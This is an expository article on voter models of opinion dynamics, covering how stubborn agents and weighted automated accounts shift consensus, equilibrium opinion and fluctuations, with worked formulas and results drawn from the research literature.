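# Bots and individuals in voter models: how the influence of automated accounts changes consensus

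## The voter model and how copying leads to consensus

The voter model is a mathematical model of how opinions spread through a population by copying. Each person holds one of two opinions, 0 or 1, which might represent yes and no in a referendum or two parties in an election. A randomly chosen person adopts the current opinion of someone they listen to, and this process repeats. An opinion's only advantage is the number of people who hold it. Researchers use the model to study when copying alone leads to consensus and how long that takes. To represent bots, they add accounts that never copy anyone.

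Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced the rule in 1973 to describe competition between species, according to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025). The name "voter model" comes from Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, a work of pure probability theory. Physicists took up the model later, and Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, describe it as one of the few random processes of its kind that can be solved exactly. The model's appeal was never its realism, and Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, suggests viewing even the more elaborate versions as "instructive theoretical games" until someone fits their parameters to social data.

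### The copying rule

Take N individuals, an individual being an ordinary user whose opinion can change, and write x for the share of them who hold opinion 1. One update runs like this:

1. Pick one individual at random, each with the same chance.
2. Pick one of the accounts this individual listens to, again at random. This account is the source.
3. The individual adopts the source's current opinion. If the two already agree, nothing changes.

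Then the next update begins. The individual does not weigh reasons, remember earlier encounters or ask for a second view.

The simplest setting is a complete network, in which everyone can hear everyone else. Suppose five people form one. Ana, Ben and Cleo start with opinion 1, and Dan and Eve start with opinion 0. Five updates might go as follows.

| Update | What happens | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | x |
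|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Dan copies Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Ben copies Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Ana copies Eve | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Ben copies Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Eve copies Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

These five updates make one round. A round is N updates, so each individual gets one turn on average, but here Ben happened to get two and Cleo none. Eve's opinion reached Ben through Ana, although Ben never consulted Eve.

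The voter model can update one person at a time, but Shirzadi and colleagues define it with everybody copying at the same moment. Under that rule, two people who disagree and listen only to each other would swap opinions forever.

### Why the average stays put and consensus still comes

At the start of the example, x goes up if the person chosen to update holds 0 (chance 2/5) and copies one of the three people holding 1 among the other four (chance 3/4). The chance of both is 6/20, or 30%. x goes down if the chosen person holds 1 (chance 3/5) and copies one of the two people holding 0 (chance 2/4), which also has a 30% chance. In the other 40% of cases, nothing changes.

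The share x of individuals holding a given opinion is as likely to rise as to fall in any update, because both changes require a pair with one person from each camp and differ only in which of the two copies the other. With N individuals, each change has probability x(1 − x)N/(N − 1), which is almost exactly x(1 − x) in a large population. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) uses the latter form. Since either change moves x by 1/N, the expected value of x stays the same however long the process runs.

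The average of x over many runs from the same start stays constant. In any single run, x wanders until it reaches 0 or 1, then stays there because nobody has a different opinion left to copy.

x must eventually reach 0 or 1, because chance can take the group from any mixed state to consensus. This happens if the people holding 0 update one after another and each copies someone holding 1. In the group of five, the longest such run starts from a single holder of opinion 1 and takes four updates, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.36%. Every stretch of four updates therefore has at least a 0.36% chance of producing consensus, whatever came before. After 2,000 such stretches, the chance that the group still disagrees is below one in a thousand, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. This bound is very crude (the five need about 12 updates on average), but the same reasoning applies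 to any finite number of people. The network does not have to be complete either; *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) treats consensus as a trivial fact for any finite connected network.

Let p be the probability that everyone ends with opinion 1. The final share of people holding opinion 1 is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p. The expected share does not change over time, so p equals the starting share x. If three people out of five start with opinion 1, it has a 60% chance of taking over the whole group. If only one person in a group of a hundred starts with it, the chance is 1%.

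We can also see this by following opinions backward in time. Each person's final opinion came from a source, who had it from an earlier source, and so on back to somebody at the start. If two people's chains meet in the same person at the same moment, they coincide from there back to the start. Holley and Liggett built their analysis on this type of correspondence between opinions and their sources. In a finite population, if the process runs long enough, all the chains merge and lead back to a single ancestor, whose initial opinion everyone now holds. On a complete network that ancestor is equally likely to be anyone, so the ancestor held opinion 1 with probability x.

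Both arguments depend on the individual copying just one source. If individuals instead asked three random sources and adopted the majority opinion, then at x = 0.6 the majority would favor opinion 1 with probability 0.648. x would rise more often than it fell, and in a large population the bigger camp would almost always win. Starnini and colleagues classify models of agreement by this difference. In some, a steady drift produces consensus fairly quickly, while in the voter model consensus arises by chance alone and can take a long time.

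### How long consensus takes

Write T(x) for the average number of rounds until consensus. An update takes 1/N of a round, after which x has moved up, moved down or stayed, and the wait begins afresh from there:

T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x) T(x + 1/N) + x(1 − x) T(x − 1/N) + [1 − 2x(1 − x)] T(x)

For large N this becomes the differential equation T″(x) = −N/[x(1 − x)]. The wait is zero when everyone already agrees, so T(0) = T(1) = 0, and the solution, which Sood and colleagues and Redner both derive, is

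T(x) = −N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 100 and x = 0.6, opinion 1 has a 60% chance of winning and the wait is about 67 rounds, or some 6,700 single updates. It is shorter when the larger camp wins (61 rounds on average) than when the smaller one does (77). An even split takes longest, at 69 rounds. A lone dissenter is usually gone after five or six, but in the rare run where that person's opinion conquers the other 99 people, the conquest takes about 100 rounds.

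The formula treats x as continuous, which introduces little error for a group of a hundred. An exact count over every possible state gives 66 rounds for that group. The formula is rough for very small groups. It gives 3.4 rounds for the five people above, who need 2.3.

The factor N matters more than the curve it multiplies. A random walk with steps of 1/N needs on the order of N² steps, or N rounds, to cover a distance comparable to 1. A million individuals who start at x = 0.6 therefore need around 673,000 rounds, which is more than 1,800 years if each of them reconsiders once a day. Over a single year, x would typically change by little more than one percentage point. The guarantee of consensus therefore matters in practice for small groups. For a large population made up only of copying individuals, the voter model mostly predicts that the overall split stays about where it is, while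 individuals keep changing their minds.

### Networks in which some people have more links

On real social networks, a few accounts have very many links and most have few. If we assume for simplicity that every link runs both ways, an individual with many links can be copied by many others but gets no more turns to copy than anyone else. The plain share x is then no longer constant on average. Sood and colleagues show that the share does stay constant on average if each individual is counted in proportion to their number of links. The chance of consensus on opinion 1 equals the initial value of this link-weighted share.

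The extreme case is a star, in which every other individual is linked only to a central hub. With 100 people around it, the hub has 100 links and each of the others has one. If only the hub starts with opinion 1, that opinion wins half the time, although fewer than one person in a hundred holds it at the start. Consensus is also fast, and by Redner's calculation the number of rounds does not grow with the size of the star. Very uneven networks generally reach consensus sooner than even ones. Where everybody has the same number of links, the chance of winning is again x, and distance can make consensus much slower. The time grows as N² for individuals in a line and as N ln N on a flat grid.

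The hub is powerful because individuals in the voter model choose a neighbor to copy. Sood and colleagues compare this with the invasion process, in which a randomly picked individual pushes their opinion onto a neighbor. In the star, the hub can then push to only one person at a time while 100 others keep overwriting it, and the chance that its opinion becomes the consensus falls from one half to about one in 10,000. Claims that well-connected accounts are powerful therefore depend on the assumption that listeners choose whom to copy.

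### The link to averaging models

In another family of models, an opinion is a number, such as a degree of support for a reform between 0 and 1. The best known is the French–DeGroot model, named after John French and Morris DeGroot. Each person repeatedly replaces their number with a weighted average of the numbers held by the people they listen to.

The voter model also follows DeGroot's rule, with probabilities in place of opinions. When an individual's turn comes, they copy each source with some fixed chance, so their new probability of holding opinion 1 is the average of the sources' probabilities, weighted by those chances. If Ana is equally likely to copy Ben, who holds opinion 1 with probability 0.9, and Cleo, who holds it with probability 0.3, then after her turn Ana holds it with probability 0.6. Redner's equation for the expected opinions has the same form, with each individual's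 expected opinion moving toward the average of their neighbors' at a speed proportional to the gap.

The voter model and DeGroot's averaging model match only in their expected values. In a complete network of 100 people where 60 start at 1 and 40 at 0, DeGroot's rule brings everyone near 0.6 within a few rounds. The voter rule takes about 67 rounds and leaves everyone at 1 or everyone at 0, though the average over many runs is also about 0.6. The averaging model is enough for working out where an outside influence moves the average, and it is much easier to handle. It can't be used to work out how far opinion swings around that average or whether people end up agreeing.

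### Stubborn agents, bots and influence weight

Unanimity doesn't match ordinary experience, and one way to address this is to add people who resist changing their opinions. Mauro Mobilia took a step in this direction in his 2003 paper *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, which placed one biased individual, a "zealot", in an infinite grid of ordinary voters. The zealot still copies its neighbors but also switches spontaneously from the disfavored opinion to the favored one at a fixed rate. On a line or a flat grid, the zealot eventually brings the whole population to the favored opinion. In three dimensions, its influence fades with distance.

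*Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) distinguishes this early zealot, whose state can change, from later zealots, who never change. The later kind is the relevant one for bots. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) were motivated by the fact that repeated elections do not end in unanimity, and they found that a few such zealots on each side are enough to prevent consensus.

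A stubborn agent, which physicists call a "zealot", is any account, human or automated, whose opinion never changes. In the models, a bot is an automated account that influences individuals but is not influenced by them. A bot that always posts the same opinion is therefore a stubborn agent, and so is a party activist who has backed one side for thirty years. The equations treat the two alike because they represent an account only by its opinion and its influence on others.

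Outside voter models, people use the word "bot" more loosely. An account called a bot may have a person writing its posts and a program sending them, or an operator who steps in to answer replies. The operator may also switch to a new message when the client or the news changes, and the account is then no longer stubborn in the model's sense. A count of accounts that look automated can therefore be higher or lower than the number of accounts that act like the bots in a voter model.

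Accounts also differ in influence. An account's influence weight w is how likely individuals are to copy it, relative to an ordinary individual, whose weight is 1. This changes only the second step of the copying rule, in which the listener now picks a source with probability proportional to its weight. *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (2012) gives the rule for networks in which each link has its own weight. The chance of copying along a link is that link's weight divided by the total weight of all the listener's links. Influence weight is the simpler case in which an account has the same weight for everyone who hears it.

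If one bot with w = 5 joins a complete network of 100 individuals, the individual whose turn it is to update chooses among 99 others with weight 1 each and the bot, for a total weight of 104. That individual copies the bot with probability 5/104, or 4.8%, and each other individual with probability just under 1%. A weight above 1 can represent an account that posts more or that people find more convincing, and a weight below 1 can represent an account they partly ignore. Mobilia and colleagues gave every zealot a weight of 1. Any positive weight on an account that never copies others upsets the balance between upward and downward steps in an opinion's share, so the starting share no longer determines each opinion's chance of winning.

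## How a bot's influence weight changes the average opinion

When a population includes accounts that never change their opinion, the opinions and influence of those accounts determine the long-run result. Mobilia and colleagues calculated that result for such accounts, called zealots, when they are as persuasive as everyone else. *Opinion Dynamics in the Presence of Bots* (Shukla, Sahasrabudhe and Moharir, 2022) uses a variant of the voter model in which a bot's influence can differ from an individual's. It gives a method for calculating how many bots are needed to reach a given opinion target in a complete network, depending on the model's other parameters.

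Earlier models also included fixed influences that count for more or less than one person. *Voting Contagion* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2016) models US elections with a voter model in which "fixed" nodes represent influences from outside voters' own circles, such as party loyalty or the media. The number of these nodes can be a fraction, and a smaller number represents a weaker connection between voters and the outside influence, so 0.2 of a fixed node has the same effect as one bot with w = 0.2. Fractions also arise when zealots reach only part of a population. According to Starnini and colleagues, such a model maps onto one in which everybody hears a fractional number of zealots, so a weight below 1 can also roughly represent a bot that many people never see. This weight differs from the bots' "strength" in a later model, *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh,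 Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026), which measures how firmly a bot leans toward opinion 1.

The standard calculation for zealots extends to weighted bots with one change: it adds up influence weights where it used to count heads.

### From one update to an equation

A complete network has N individuals, a share x of whom hold opinion 1, and fixed accounts with total weight W = W1 + W0, where W1 is the weight on opinion 1 and W0 the weight on opinion 0. At each turn, one individual can copy any of the other N − 1 individuals, who each have weight 1, or any fixed account, so the total weight of the sources is N − 1 + W.

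In one update, the chances that x goes up or down are:

up: (1 − x)(Nx + W1)/(N − 1 + W)

down: x[N(1 − x) + W0]/(N − 1 + W)

Both expressions contain the term Nx(1 − x), which comes from individuals copying each other. It cancels when we subtract one from the other, just as it does in a population without bots. What remains is (1 − x)W1 − xW0, or W1 − Wx. Each change moves x by 1/N and a round has N updates, so over one round x changes on average by (W1 − Wx)/(N − 1 + W). In a population of any size the 1 makes no practical difference, and the equation becomes

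dx/dt = (W1 − Wx)/(N + W)

with time t in rounds.

Suppose 1,000 individuals share a network with 20 stubborn people who hold opinion 0 and 30 bots of weight 1 that hold opinion 1. Then W1 = 30 and W = 50. If 40% of the individuals agree with the bots, x rises by (30 − 50 × 0.4)/1,050, or about one percentage point per round. The rise slows as x grows and stops at x = 0.6.

The solution of the equation is

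x(t) = x* + [x(0) − x*] e^(−Wt/(N + W)), with x* = W1/W

Here x* is the equilibrium share, the long-run average share of individuals holding opinion 1. It equals the share of the fixed accounts' total weight that backs opinion 1. The gap between the current average and x* shrinks at rate W/(N + W), which is 4.8% per round in the example, so half of it is gone after about 15 rounds. The effect of the initial share x(0) fades at the same rate.

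With every weight set to 1, this is the rate equation of Mobilia and colleagues, which *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) also starts from. Braha and de Aguiar solved the model exactly on a complete network, without treating x as continuous. They found the same long-run average. When their voters copy at every turn, the speed is also the same, with N − 1 in place of N.

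Tracing opinions backward in time gives the same solution without calculus. An opinion's chain of sources ends if it reaches a fixed account, because fixed accounts don't copy anyone. Each link has a chance of about W/(N + W) of leading to a fixed account, so after t rounds a proportion e^(−Wt/(N + W)) of chains have not reached one. Those chains lead back to starting opinions, while the rest end at a fixed account, which holds opinion 1 with probability W1/W.

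### Why a random process follows a smooth curve

The equation describes an average, while any actual population goes through one particular sequence of random updates. Shukla and colleagues connect the two using stochastic approximation and martingales, both from probability theory.

Stochastic approximation deals with quantities that move in many small steps, each partly predictable and partly random. In the voter model, the new x equals the old x plus 1/N times the sum of the change expected from the current state and the surprise, which is the actual change minus the expected one. Whatever the history, the next surprise is zero on average. The running total of surprises is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected future value equals its present value, like a player's winnings in a fair game. Over many small steps the surprises largely cancel out, while the expected changes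 keep moving x in the same direction.

Saxena, Kumar and colleagues (2019) set out the procedure for a related model in *Influencing Opinions of Heterogeneous Populations over Finite Time Horizons*. Over a fixed stretch of time, the expected squared gap between the random path and the smooth curve is at most proportional to the step size, 1/N. They then used a standard martingale inequality to bound the probability that the final share differs from the curve by more than a chosen amount.

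For weighted bots, the expected change in x is linear in x, so calculating the average requires no approximation in N beyond the dropped 1. The theory matters for single runs. For example, if 21 bots of weight 1 join 1,000 individuals, 40% of whom agree with them, and there are no opposing bots, the average over many runs is 0.6 after 20 rounds. But a typical single run ends about eight percentage points above or below that, and nearly half of all runs end below 0.6. With a million individuals and proportionally more bots, the typical deviation is a quarter of a percentage point. The bot count from this calculation is therefore a reliable forecast for a population the size of a city, but only a rough one for a population the size of a school.

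### Bots on one side only

If every fixed account holds opinion 1, then W0 = 0 and x* = 1. Even a single bot's opinion takes over the whole population from any starting share. Kitching and colleagues observe the same for a single zealot in a finite population. Unanimous agreement on opinion 0 cannot last because someone eventually copies the zealot, and chance eventually leads the population to unanimous agreement on opinion 1, which is permanent.

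If all 1,000 individuals begin with opinion 0 and a single bot holds opinion 1, everybody eventually agrees with the bot, and the bot's weight affects only how long this takes. Each individual's opinion can be traced backward through a chain of sources, and everybody agrees with the bot once every chain ends there. The 1,000 chains start out separate, then merge with one another or end at the bot. When k chains remain, the wait for the next merger or ending averages (N − 1 + w)/[k(k − 1 + w)] rounds, where N is the number of individuals and w is the bot's weight. The average time to full conversion is the sum of these waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1.

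| Weight of the single bot | Average rounds until all 1,000 individuals agree with it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,880 |
| 1 | 1,640 |
| 5 | 520 |

For a bot of weight 1, the sum is close to N × π²/6, or 1.64 rounds per individual. The bot always prevails, whereas an ordinary person who held the same minority view and could be talked out of it would prevail only once in a thousand runs. If individuals reconsider once a day, the bot needs four and a half years on average. Multiplying its weight by 25 makes conversion only about eleven times faster, because the extra weight shortens the wait for the last chain to reach the bot almost proportionally but barely changes the pace of mergers among individuals.

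Most of the bots' influence reaches individuals through other individuals. With 21 bots of weight 1 and 1,000 individuals, each update has about a 2% chance of copying a bot. After 20 rounds, a third of individuals' opinions trace back to a bot. Only about 2% of individuals copied their current opinion directly from a bot, so counting only those individuals would miss nearly all of the effect.

The speed W/(N + W) never exceeds 1, however large the bots' weight, because individuals change their opinions only when it is their turn to update. Raising the average opinion from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore takes at least 0.41 rounds, even if everyone who updates copies a bot.

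The prediction that the bots win completely depends on how a group's pull grows with its size. In the voter model, a group twice as large has twice the pull. Kitching and colleagues also study versions in which the pull grows with the group's size raised to a power q. If q is below 1, a small group has more pull than its size would suggest, and dissenters become harder to win over as they become rarer. With q = 0.5 and the same proportion of bots, 21 per 1,000 individuals, in a very large population, setting the upward and downward rates equal gives an equilibrium share of 51%, compared with 100% under the ordinary voter rule and 50% without bots. A finite population would still end in agreement with the bots, but it might stay near an even split for a very long time first. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments with human participants have found this less-than-proportional influence.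 If that also holds for bots online, total victory is the linear model's least trustworthy prediction.

### Equally weighted bots on both sides

If bots are the only fixed accounts and all have the same weight w, with B1 of them holding opinion 1 and B0 holding opinion 0, then the average opinion is x* = wB1/(wB1 + wB0), and w cancels out. With 30 bots holding opinion 1 and 20 holding opinion 0, the average is 60% whether individuals nearly ignore bots or find them three times as persuasive as people.

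The weight still affects how fast the average moves. With 1,000 individuals and these 50 bots, the average closes half of its gap to 60% in 70 rounds if w = 0.2 and in just over five if w = 3. A lower weight also widens the random swings around the average. So if a platform cut the reach of all automated accounts by the same factor, the average would drift toward the same point, but more slowly.

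Braha and de Aguiar stress that outside influences of opposite bias do not cancel. Adding 1,000 bots of weight 1 to each side of a population of 1,000 leaves x* at 50%, but people then copy bots two-thirds of the time. A population that had settled at 80% for some other reason would move to an even split within a few rounds.

The weight w also cancels only if every fixed account has the same weight. If 30 bots of weight 1 oppose 20 bots of weight 3, on average only a third of the individuals hold the larger group's opinion. The fixed accounts with a different weight may more often be people than bots.

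### Bots against stubborn people

Let B bots of weight w hold opinion 1 and S stubborn people of weight 1 hold opinion 0. Then

x* = wB/(wB + S)

and the weight no longer cancels. Thirty bots against 20 stubborn people produce an average of 23% at w = 0.2, 60% at w = 1 and 82% at w = 3. Whether the bots' side has a majority in the long run depends entirely on how persuasive people find them relative to a committed human.

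The formula does not include the number of ordinary individuals. Taken literally, 30 bots and 20 stubborn people would hold a population of a million at 60% on average. But the average would approach 60% very slowly, with half of the initial gap remaining after almost 14,000 rounds, or 38 years at one update a day. A larger population also probably contains more stubborn people. If they make up a fixed proportion, the number of bots needed to match them grows with the population.

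The number of bots B and their weight w enter every formula only as the product wB. For example, 150 bots with weight 0.2, which people mostly ignore, have the same effect as 30 bots with weight 1, which people trust as much as each other. Observing opinions, for however long, can't distinguish these two cases, so w has to be estimated another way, for instance from an experiment in which people respond to accounts they know or suspect to be automated.

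Even the product is hard to recover from an average alone. Braha and de Aguiar fitted the total fixed influence on each side to US presidential results by county, for most states and every election from 1920 to 2012. A state's average vote share gave them only the ratio between the two sides, because an average of 60% fits influences of 30 and 20 as well as 3,000 and 2,000. They had to use the spread between counties to find the total. Their fixed influence includes party loyalty, ideology and the media, and they could not isolate any one source. Anyone trying to infer the influence of bots from election results would face the same difficulty.

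### How many bots it takes to reach a target

Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou (2022), in *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots*, turned the equilibrium formula around to ask how many zealots would move a group to a chosen average. Their aim was to open up an online community in which all the stubborn members are on one side, so that, left alone, everyone would end up agreeing with them. Dividing their answer by the weight gives the number of bots:

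B = (S/w) × x*/(1 − x*)

Against 20 stubborn people, it takes 20 bots of weight 1 to bring the average opinion to 50%, 30 to reach 60%, 80 to reach 80% and 180 to reach 90%. Each further percentage point takes more bots than the one before. Vendeville and colleagues checked the unweighted formula in simulations with 100 users, 40 zealots on one side and 20 on the other, and the averages came close to the predicted two-thirds on all four kinds of network they tried.

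Equilibrium may take too long to matter to somebody running a campaign, who has to reach the target by a certain date. If there are no opponents, the share of individuals who still disagree with the bots shrinks at rate wB/(N + wB). Reaching a target within T rounds therefore takes

B = N L/[w(T − L)], where L = ln[(1 − starting share)/(1 − target share)]

To move the average opinion from 0.4 to 0.6, L is ln 1.5, or 0.405. With N = 1,000 and T = 20, the bots need a total weight of 20.7, so 21 bots of weight 1 are enough.

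If a campaign has both a deadline and opponents, there is no such simple formula, but one can find the number of bots needed by trying different values of B in the solution for x(t). The next table gives this number for 1,000 individuals and a target average of 0.6, rounded up to a whole bot.

| Weight w | Long-run average, 20 stubborn opponents | From 0.4 within 20 rounds, no opponents | From 0.4 within 20 rounds, 20 stubborn opponents |
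|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 104 | 219 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 | 44 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 15 |

The 30 bots that suffice in the long run would have brought the average only to 52% by round 20. The only feature of the population that affects the number of bots needed in the long run is how many opponents it has. The number needed to meet a deadline without opponents is proportional to the population, so a million individuals would require about 20,700 bots of weight 1. A small group of bots is therefore a much greater threat to a small community, or to one where opinion has years to drift, than to a national electorate in the last weeks before a vote.

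The table assumes that people who discount a bot copy somebody else instead. Mobilia and colleagues use a persuasion strength, which is the probability that a listener adopts the opinion of a source picked without regard to weight. They set it to 1 for everyone. If it were 0.2 for bots, a listener who picked a bot would usually keep their current opinion for that turn. The long-run average would be the same as with w = 0.2, but opinions would move more slowly, and the campaign with a deadline and no opponents would need 113 bots rather than 104. Persuasion strength cannot exceed 1, so this version has no equivalent of a bot that is three times as influential as a person.

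Bots may also provoke resistance. Vendeville and colleagues consider a "backfire effect" in which each zealot added to one side turns α ordinary users into zealots for the other. With α = 0.25 and bots of weight 1, reaching an average of 0.6 against 20 stubborn people takes 48 bots instead of 30, and no number of bots can raise the average above 0.8. Adding weights to their formula changes this ceiling to w/(w + α). For bots of weight 0.2 the ceiling is 0.44, so they can never reach the target of 0.6, which 150 of them would reach without backfire. For bots of weight 3, the number needed rises only from 10 to 12. If backfire exists, then, sending out many unconvincing accounts works much less well than the simple formula suggests. The size of α is an assumption, since Vendeville and colleagues worked with synthetic data.

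### When to apply influence before a deadline

So far the bots have been active all the time. An influencer with a limited budget may have to choose when to act, and political campaigns usually save most of their advertising for the end. *Influencing Opinion Dynamics in Networks with Limited Interaction* (Gupta, Moharir and Sahasrabudhe, 2020) examines whether acting late is the best choice.

The model has T time slots, and in each one a randomly chosen individual may switch between Yes and No. In an ordinary slot, someone who holds Yes switches with probability p times the share of No among the opinions they consult, and someone who holds No switches with probability q times the share of Yes. An influencer who wants as many Yes opinions as possible at the end can take over a fixed number of slots. In those slots, the chosen individual's switching probabilities are more favorable to Yes and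 do not depend on anyone else's opinion.

The answer depends on which opinion people give up more easily:

- If p is smaller than q, so that people leave Yes less readily than No, the influencer should use the first slots.
- If p is larger than q, the last slots are best.
- If p equals q, the timing makes no difference.

In this example, the influencer controls one of five rounds, and 20% of the population starts with Yes. Everyone who updates in the controlled round adopts Yes. The model's smooth equations then give the following final shares of Yes.

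| How easily people switch | Influence in the first round | Influence in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4, q = 0.8 | 92% | 84% |
| p = q | 71% | 71% |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.4 | 33% | 65% |

Saxena and colleagues explain the pattern in their model with a mixture of temperaments by the "stickiness" of an opinion, the chance that somebody who holds it keeps it when their turn comes. If Yes is stickier, early converts win over others, who win over others in turn. If No is stickier, early converts have time to switch back. If the two are equally sticky, conversations between individuals don't shift the average either way, so any gain the influencer makes lasts, on average, until the deadline.

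This result also holds for some other patterns of who listens to whom. Gupta and colleagues proved it for individuals who consult a random sample of opinions of any size, and for networks in which everybody has the same number of links. Their simulations showed the same pattern on two common types of random network. It did not hold on a star network, because the outcome there depends heavily on whether the influencer is active when it is the hub's turn to update.

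Saxena and colleagues add "strong-willed" people, who ignore their peers but can still respond to the influencer, and "rebels", who tend toward the minority opinion. When most people are of either type, late influence works best, since early converts don't recruit others and drift back to their old habits. Early influence can be better only if most people conform and hold on to the influencer's opinion more strongly than the alternative. Because this exception is fairly narrow, the models mostly support the usual campaign practice of advertising late.

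If an operator can switch weighted bots on and off, the timing matters only when the bots face stubborn opponents, who pull the average back during every round the bots are silent. Ordinary copying alone does not move the average. For example, 44 bots that are active for 20 rounds against 20 stubborn opponents raise the average from 0.4 to 0.6. If they are active for only 10 of those rounds, the average ends at 0.44 when they use the first 10 and at 0.49 when they use the last 10.

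## Random swings in opinion when both sides have fixed accounts

Thirty bots of weight 1 against 20 stubborn people hold the average share x* at 60%, and so do three bots against two stubborn people, but opinion swings more widely in the second case. In a group of 1,000 individuals, the bots' side drops below half about 8% of the time with 30 against 20, and 31% of the time with three against two. With three against two, nearly everyone occasionally agrees on one opinion or the other. The swings never die out when both sides have fixed accounts, because unanimity ends as soon as somebody copies a fixed account on the other side.

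### From single steps to a long-run distribution

Let k be the number of individuals who hold opinion 1, so that x = k/N. The chances that one update raises or lowers x, written in terms of k, are:

up(k) = (N − k)(k + W1)/[N(N − 1 + W)]

down(k) = k(N − k + W0)/[N(N − 1 + W)]

Since k moves only one step at a time, over a long stretch it must pass from k to k + 1 as often as it passes back, give or take one crossing. If P(k) is the proportion of time the population spends at k, then

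P(k) × up(k) = P(k + 1) × down(k + 1)

and therefore

P(k + 1)/P(k) = (N − k)(k + W1)/[(k + 1)(N − k − 1 + W0)]

Multiplying these ratios from k = 0 upward, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives every P(k). This is the beta-binomial distribution with parameters W1 and W0. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) derive it this way in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*. Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues (2007) had derived it with a longer calculation in *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations*. If individuals sometimes skip their turn and keep their opinion, opinions change more slowly but the distribution stays the same.

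When W1 = W0 = 1, the top and bottom of the ratio are both (N − k)(k + 1), so every count from 0 to N is equally likely, whatever the population size.

The number of individuals with opinion 1 follows the beta-binomial distribution, which can be produced by a draw in two stages. The first stage is to draw a probability from a Beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(W1 − 1) (1 − x)^(W0 − 1). The second is to give each individual opinion 1 with that probability, independently of the others. In a large population the randomness of the second stage averages out, so the share of individuals with opinion 1 closely follows the Beta distribution.

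This may be easier to picture if we ask the individuals for their opinions one by one. The first holds opinion 1 with probability W1/W. Each answer then counts as one more fixed account on the side it names. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, a single answer of "1" raises the chance that the next person also holds 1 from 50% to 75%. If they are 50 and 50, the chance rises only to 50.5%. So when the fixed accounts are weak, you can infer a lot about everyone else's opinions from one person's.

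### What the distribution looks like for 1,000 individuals

The table gives the distribution of x when the two sides have equal weights. The standard deviation measures how far x typically lies from 0.5, and the last column gives the time the average takes to close half of any gap to 0.5.

| Weight on each side | Standard deviation of x | Time with at least 90% on one side | Time with a split between 40% and 60% | Rounds to close half the gap |
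|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 90% | 2% | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 41% | 13% | 690 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 20% | 20% | 350 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.2% | 47% | 70 |
| 50 | 0.05 | practically none | 95% | 8 |

With a value of 0.5 on each side, an even split is the least likely state. The population drifts close to one consensus, stays there for a while, and eventually crosses to the other. At 0.05 on each side, it spends nearly all its time near one consensus or the other. At 5 it fluctuates around the middle, and at 50 it rarely moves more than ten percentage points from an even split.

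By the ratio formula, P(1)/P(0) is almost exactly W1 in a large population, so the distribution changes shape at a weight of 1. If W1 is below 1, the population is unanimous for opinion 0 more often than it has a single dissenter. If W1 is above 1, a single dissenter is more common than unanimity, and two dissenters are more common still.

Physicists call the distribution at 0.5 and 0.5 "bimodal" because it has two peaks. Starnini and colleagues warn against reading this as a society divided into two camps, since the peaks describe how the count of individuals varies over time. A population with a two-peaked distribution is usually near agreement at any one moment, while a single peak in the middle indicates a divided population.

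### Why the number of individuals drops out

We can trace two individuals' opinions backward through their sources. At each link, a chain can reach the other chain, with weight 1, or a fixed account, with weight W. Otherwise it moves on to another individual. The chance that the chains meet before either reaches a fixed account is therefore 1/(W + 1). If they meet, the two individuals agree; otherwise, their opinions are independent draws from the fixed accounts.

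N does not appear in that chance. A larger population makes both events rarer in the same proportion, so it delays the outcome without changing the odds. The probability 1/(W + 1) is also the correlation between any two individuals' opinions, and in a large population it sets the size of the swings:

variance of x = x*(1 − x*)/(W + 1)

Five bots of weight 1 on each side therefore produce a standard deviation of 0.15 both in a town of 1,000, where the ten bots are about 1% of accounts, and in a city of a million, where they are 0.001%.

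In 2007, Mobilia and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters with between 2 and 512 zealots, who never change their opinion, split evenly between the two sides. They compared the results with an approximate equation for the distribution of opinion. The width of the distribution was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of zealots and did not depend on the number of voters. From eight zealots upward, the curves had practically the same shape once rescaled. With unequal sides, such as 120 zealots against 60, the distribution centered on the ratio of zealots on each side. Simulations on a two-dimensional grid gave nearly the same widths, although two opposing zealots placed side by side largely canceled each other's influence, and the voters around them drifted toward consensus.

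Mobilia and colleagues compared their model with US presidential elections between 1876 and 2004, using only those in which few people voted for anyone but the top two candidates. The winner's share in these elections ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. They plotted the results over simulated runs with 2, 16 and 128 zealots, with 3,000 rounds representing the 128 years. The resemblance is only visual, since they chose the time scale and did not fit the number of zealots. They also expected the wait for a large majority to grow exponentially with the number of zealots, and suggested that this might be why small majorities govern so many democracies.

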